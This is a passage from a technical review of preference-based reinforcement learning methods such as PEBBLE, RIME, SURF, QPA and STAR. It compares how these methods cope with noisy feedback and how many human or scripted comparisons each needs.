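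Li, Kethireddy and Das obtained similar results in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They reversed between 10% and 40% of the answers at random and ran each condition five times. On Walker, PEBBLE's return fell from 864 with 10% of answers wrong to 127 with 40% wrong. On Quadruped, it scored 130 with 30% wrong, almost the same as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. *STRAPPER* (2023) also describes PEBBLE as brittle when many answers are wrong, but says that on Walker, having too few comparisons seemed to hurt more than errors did.

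Methods that save comparisons may be more sensitive to the teacher's errors. Cheng and colleagues tested three successors to PEBBLE that were designed to need less feedback. Averaged over five error rates, all three did worse than PEBBLE on each of six tasks.

### Which answers are wrong also matters

People err more often when two clips look alike or a detail is hard to see. Li and colleagues built scripted teachers whose errors follow this pattern and compared them with teachers that made the same number of errors at random.

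The clearest example comes from CartPole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The teacher was a small vision-language model, an AI system that can describe and compare images. It was wrong in 46% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the agent still learned. Most of the errors concerned images in which the pole leaned at similar angles, so the reward model could still learn that upright was better than fallen. With random errors at the same rate, the agent failed completely. The vision-language model was wrong just as often in a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, and was no use as a teacher there.

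The results for PEBBLE are less consistent. On Meta-World tasks, confusing similar segments did less harm than random errors in 10 of 12 conditions, as expected, but on locomotion tasks this was true in only 5 of 12. Another teacher erred on pairs that differed in the force of the robot's movements and for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. PEBBLE scored lower with this teacher than with random errors in 11 of 12 locomotion conditions, but in only 3 of 12 Meta-World conditions. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they show that an error rate alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will learn.

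Whether a program can filter out errors also depends on their pattern. RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. It sets aside answers that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions and reverses any answer the model gave a probability below one in a thousand. With 30% random errors, this raised the return on Walker from 431 to 741 and the success rate in pressing the button from 22% to 80%.

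The filter is weaker when a wrong answer barely contradicts the reward model's prediction. Li and colleagues created such errors by mislabeling the pairs that the model could least separate. On Cheetah, with 40% of answers wrong, RIME scored 2 with these errors and plain PEBBLE scored 188. With random errors at the same rate, RIME led by 309 to 234. On Quadruped, RIME kept its lead over PEBBLE even with errors on the hard pairs.

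Human error rates can be much higher than the 10% in B-Pref. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach Hopper a backflip, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with the hand-written backflip reward from 2017. RIME learned to perform repeated backflips from 100 of these comparisons, while PEBBLE did significantly worse. Some of the disagreements may not have been mistakes, because the hand-written reward had produced a less elegant backflip than human comparisons did.

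## How much have later methods saved, and do the savings hold with people?

PEBBLE learned a backflip from 50 human comparisons, but it needed up to 50,000 scripted ones to sweep an object into a hole. Most later methods keep its off-policy learning and relabelling but change how the reward model learns, how they select comparisons, or how far the policy relies on uncertain estimates. Researchers report that these methods need about six to twenty times less feedback on simulated tasks with a scripted teacher, but few have tested these savings with people.

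### Free labels from confident predictions

The replay buffer holds many segments that no teacher has judged. Ibarz and colleagues gained little from using such segments in Atari games, but *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used them successfully in robot control. Its program draws random pairs of unjudged segments, and the reward model predicts which segment in each pair the teacher would prefer. If the model gives one segment a probability above 0.99, the program treats the prediction as the teacher's answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this requires the two segments' predicted rewards to differ by more than ln 99, or about 4.6. The program ignores less confident predictions because wrong labels can do a lot of damage.

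Training on predictions a model already makes with high confidence changes it little, so Park and colleagues also crop the segments. The program takes a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each 60-step segment in a pair and keeps the original answer. Both stretches have the same length but may start at different points. A person who prefers one clip will probably still prefer it after a slight trim, so one comparison provides many training examples. For pairs that no one has judged, the program uses the full segments to assign a label and trains the model on the crops, which pushes it towards consistent predictions.

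With 400 comparisons, SURF opened a window with a robot arm almost every time, as did SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE succeeded about half the time with the same number of comparisons. Its original experiments used 2,500 for this task, about six times as many. SURF matched SAC on four of the six arm tasks. On Walker, cropping and confident labels each helped on their own and helped more together. The gain was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons.

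### Pretraining on earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers has experience that is relevant to doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used such experience to pretrain the reward model. They chose model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. With $\psi$ for the weights, $D_i$ for the comparisons from earlier task $i$, and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, the program minimises

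$$\sum_i L\left(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\right)$$

The expression in the brackets is the set of weights after one trial step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$, so MAML scores the starting weights by how well the model does after that step. Suppose one earlier task rewards moving left and another rewards moving right. MAML favours weights from which one step leads to either answer, whereas minimising the loss before the step would produce a model that rates the two equally.

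On a new task, the program resets to the pretrained weights after each feedback session and adapts them again to all the comparisons collected so far. Agents did worse without this reset.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others. They allowed from 200 comparisons for closing a window or door to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE's designers had used up to 20 times as many. The agents eventually matched SAC on every task except pressing a button, while PEBBLE learned little with so few comparisons. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person could answer 2,500 in two to three and a half hours.

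The twentyfold saving excludes the comparisons used in pretraining. The ten earlier tasks came in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. At three seconds each, a person would need 1,250 hours to answer them. A script could answer them here because the earlier tasks had programmed rewards. The method therefore suits a laboratory that has already solved a family of similar tasks, and it doesn't reduce the comparisons needed for the first one. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a very different task. Their version of PEBBLE also had no exploration phase, which they had found helped little on arm tasks.

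### Asking about current behaviour

PEBBLE draws its queries from a large store of past behaviour, some of which the agent has abandoned. Once a robot can walk, comparing two old clips of it twitching on the floor is of little use. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the current policy was unlikely to produce the segments PEBBLE selected. They argue that this is why elaborate rules for query selection often do little better than random choice. On-policy methods avoid the problem because they draw queries only from recent behaviour.

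The QPA method picks random pairs of segments from the agent's most recent episodes, usually the last ten. Half of the critic's training data also comes from these episodes, and the other half comes from the whole replay buffer. QPA crops each pair in 20 different ways and uses one reward model instead of PEBBLE's three.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. If the reward model is wrong by $\epsilon$ on average over the steps the current policy visits, this adds at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the average error in that policy's estimated values. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1. Mistakes about behaviour the policy never shows do not affect the bound. However, the bound covers only how well the critic evaluates the current policy. To improve, an agent also has to judge actions it does not yet take.

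When Hu and colleagues changed only PEBBLE's query selection, its scores rose considerably on three locomotion tasks. QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of its queries came from the whole buffer. The table shows some of their results, averaged over five runs with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Comparisons | SAC with true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
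| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 reported combinations of task and budget. On the arm tasks, though, it led PEBBLE by only five to seven percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was often about 40 points. The evidence for QPA is therefore much stronger in locomotion.

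Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, agree that questions should concern behaviour the current policy is likely to show, but argue that asking only such questions makes the guidance too local. The model can overfit to early feedback, and the agent then overestimates the value of its actions. Their method, PoLiCER, uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and the value network trained on it. They report that it consistently outperforms earlier methods in locomotion and manipulation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly object that work on choosing better questions has neglected how little of the possible behaviour the stored comparisons cover.

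McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments provide similar evidence. Their reward models, trained mostly on examples of skilled running, worked poorly for training new agents. Questions about an agent's current behaviour may help that agent but still produce a reward model that is of little use for training another.

### Limiting overconfidence

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss function to reduce overfitting. Suppose the teacher prefers the first of two segments. The usual loss is 0.127 if the model predicts a reward 2 higher for that segment, 0.018 if it is 4 higher, and 0.002 if it is 6 higher. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training always favours a larger gap. With few comparisons, the network can widen the gaps by memorising the segments.

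STAR replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

$$R_1 - R_2 = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With a smoothing $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. It rises to 0.42 at a gap of 4, so training shrinks gaps that are too large. Bai and colleagues used 0.05, which puts the lowest loss at a gap of about 2.9. Tasks with few comparisons benefited from more smoothing than tasks with many.

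The second part of STAR concerns the critic, which can overrate actions the agent has never tried. Bai and colleagues trained an additional, more conservative critic that uses only actions stored in the replay buffer. A penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the actions this critic rates highly. On Cheetah, SURF overestimated the value of its behaviour by 32%, and STAR by 7%. STAR scored 714 on this task with both parts, 609 without smoothing, 580 without the policy penalty and 492 without either.

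The main comparison of methods covers three locomotion tasks and three arm tasks, with 100 to 4,000 scripted comparisons per task. A score of 1 means a method did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. MRN, a 2022 method, adjusts the reward model based on how well the critic performs.

| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Robot arm | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
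| All six | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The perfect score on arm tasks is hard to reconcile with the paper's tests of STAR's components, in which the full method opened a window in 65% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 81%. For STAR to score 1.00, SAC would have needed similarly low success rates.

### Why does SURF fall below PEBBLE?

Park and colleagues found SURF better than PEBBLE on every task they tried, but Bai and colleagues found it worse on average. The papers used different budgets for some tasks, such as opening a window, where SURF had 400 comparisons in its own paper and 100 in the STAR paper. A reward model trained on so few comparisons may make wrong predictions with high confidence, and SURF would then train it on those predictions. But in SURF's own paper, its advantage on Walker was largest with the smallest budgets.

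Tuning may also matter. Park and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.99 on some tasks and 0.999 on others, and used networks with three layers of 256 units for arm tasks. Bai and colleagues used the same settings for all the methods, including networks with two layers of 1,024 units.

Neither explanation accounts for the results of Hu and colleagues, who ran SURF with its published code and the additional settings from its paper. SURF scored below PEBBLE in six of their 15 combinations, including all three arm tasks. Two of the six, Cheetah with 100 comparisons and Quadruped with 1,000, used the same budgets as Park and colleagues. On Cheetah the difference was 59 points, but the standard deviation between runs was over 160 for both methods, so five runs are too few to rank them there.

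STAR's lead over SURF is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance alone, although STAR's designers reported it. In each of these papers the new method performs best, and none compares SURF, few-shot learning, QPA and STAR under the same conditions. The papers support the claim that a few hundred scripted comparisons can now suffice where PEBBLE used thousands, but they do not establish which method needs the fewest.

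### Letting a vision-language model answer

Another way to save human time is to have an AI system answer some of the questions. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) introduced ROVED, which uses a small vision-language model to score how well an image matches a written task description, such as "open the door". ROVED treats the segment with the higher total score as the preferred one. It filters these answers much as RIME does, but sends some of the doubtful pairs to a more reliable oracle instead of setting them all aside. It also uses the oracle's answers to improve the small model.

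ROVED matched PEBBLE on Meta-World tasks with 50 to 80% fewer questions to the oracle. Reusing the improved model on related tasks raised the total saving to between 75 and 90%. The oracle can be a person or a larger vision-language model, so these percentages do not directly measure how much human time was saved.

*SPEAR* sends every comparison to a vision-language model. Such models often decline to answer when two clips look alike, so the program scores each pair by multiplying the predicted chance of an answer by the information the answer would provide. It prefers a pair worth 0.5 bits with an 80% chance of an answer, which scores 0.40, to a pair worth 0.9 bits with a 20% chance, which scores 0.18. At the start, the agent follows a rough reward that the model has written as code, which gets the robot arm moving towards the relevant objects.

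SPEAR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65.3% for the best earlier method of this kind. It also learned three tasks directly on a real robot.

### Tests with people

Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs of clips chosen for the reward models' disagreement often looked identical to people, although a scripted teacher can separate two arm movements by a tiny difference in reward. They therefore let people skip questions, counted the skips towards the budget, and chose more of the pairs at random. Part of the benefit of clever query selection may thus depend on a teacher that can detect differences people can't see.

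In the main human experiment, one expert who knew the method and the benchmarks trained agents on four simulated tasks. The budgets ranged from 36 comparisons, for moving a point to a hidden goal, to 100, for closing a door. In each session, which took between 22 minutes and about an hour, the expert trained four agents in parallel, two with few-shot learning and two with PEBBLE. Few-shot learning closed the window after 64 comparisons, while PEBBLE failed completely. PEBBLE made progress on closing the door, probably because slamming the arm into it works. Pretraining had biased the few-shot reward model towards grasping the handle first.

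Four people, all familiar with robot learning, also taught a simulated two-joint arm to reach a hidden target, using 48 comparisons per agent. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for each of them. Its performance began to decline when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. These results suggest that the saving can hold with people, but the sample is tiny, and the pretraining still relied on scripted answers.

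The same paper includes a test on a real Franka Panda robot arm, using policies trained in simulation, apparently from scripted comparisons. When reaching for two positions, the few-shot agents missed by 6.1 and 5.6 cm on average, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE's agents. When pushing a block, their average errors were 18.8 and 5.6 cm, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm for PEBBLE's. The few-shot agents were more accurate each time, but their average errors still exceeded the researchers' limits for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The experiment tests transfer from simulation to hardware and provides little evidence about human teachers.

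Bai and colleagues used 50 human comparisons for each of four behaviours, including a Hopper backflip, and showed the results on video. PEBBLE's designers had already taught Hopper a backflip with the same number of comparisons, so this demonstration shows no further saving.

Their tests on fixed recordings provide better evidence. The agent learns from stored behaviour and 100 to 1,000 existing human comparisons per task, without exploring. Informed annotators made the comparisons by watching three-second clips. On four maze tasks STAR averaged 58.7, compared with 58.8 for a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. On four locomotion tasks it scored 91.5, compared with 90.3 for the best algorithm with the true reward. On four arm tasks it came second among the preference-based methods.

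Bai and colleagues report that STAR improved on the best existing methods by 29.7% on the maze and locomotion tasks. Going by their averages, the improvement over DTR, the strongest rival in their results, is only about 4%. The absolute scores are more informative because they show that a few hundred careful human comparisons can be enough when useful behaviour has already been recorded.

Crowdworkers can supply usable comparisons. The Uni-RLHF project (2024) collected their feedback on more than 30 tasks for learning from fixed recordings. Agents trained on this feedback performed competitively with agents trained on well-designed manual rewards.

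### Would a script give the same answers as a person?

In a 2025 study of acrobatic drone flight, hand-written rewards agreed with human preferences in only 60.7% of comparisons, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A scripted teacher that used these rewards would therefore contradict the person in 39.3% of comparisons, close to the rate of nearly 40% in RIME's backflip experiment.

Such disagreement is systematic, unlike the random errors in B-Pref, which partly cancel out as comparisons accumulate. A script that overvalues speed, for instance, will do so every time, so more comparisons bring the agent closer to the script's reward rather than to what the person wants. An agent could reach the maximum score on such a benchmark with very few comparisons and still fly in a way that people dislike.

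The drone figure should not be applied to every task, because acrobatics is partly a matter of style, whereas people and programs can easily agree on whether a drawer is open. The disagreement rate also depends on how similar the compared clips are, and some disagreement may come from careless human answers. When the goal is a fixed position, as in Hejna and Sadigh's reaching task, it makes sense to count a person's disagreement with the programmed reward as human error. For a backflip or a drone manoeuvre, the person's judgement defines the goal, so disagreement may instead come from a fault in the reward.
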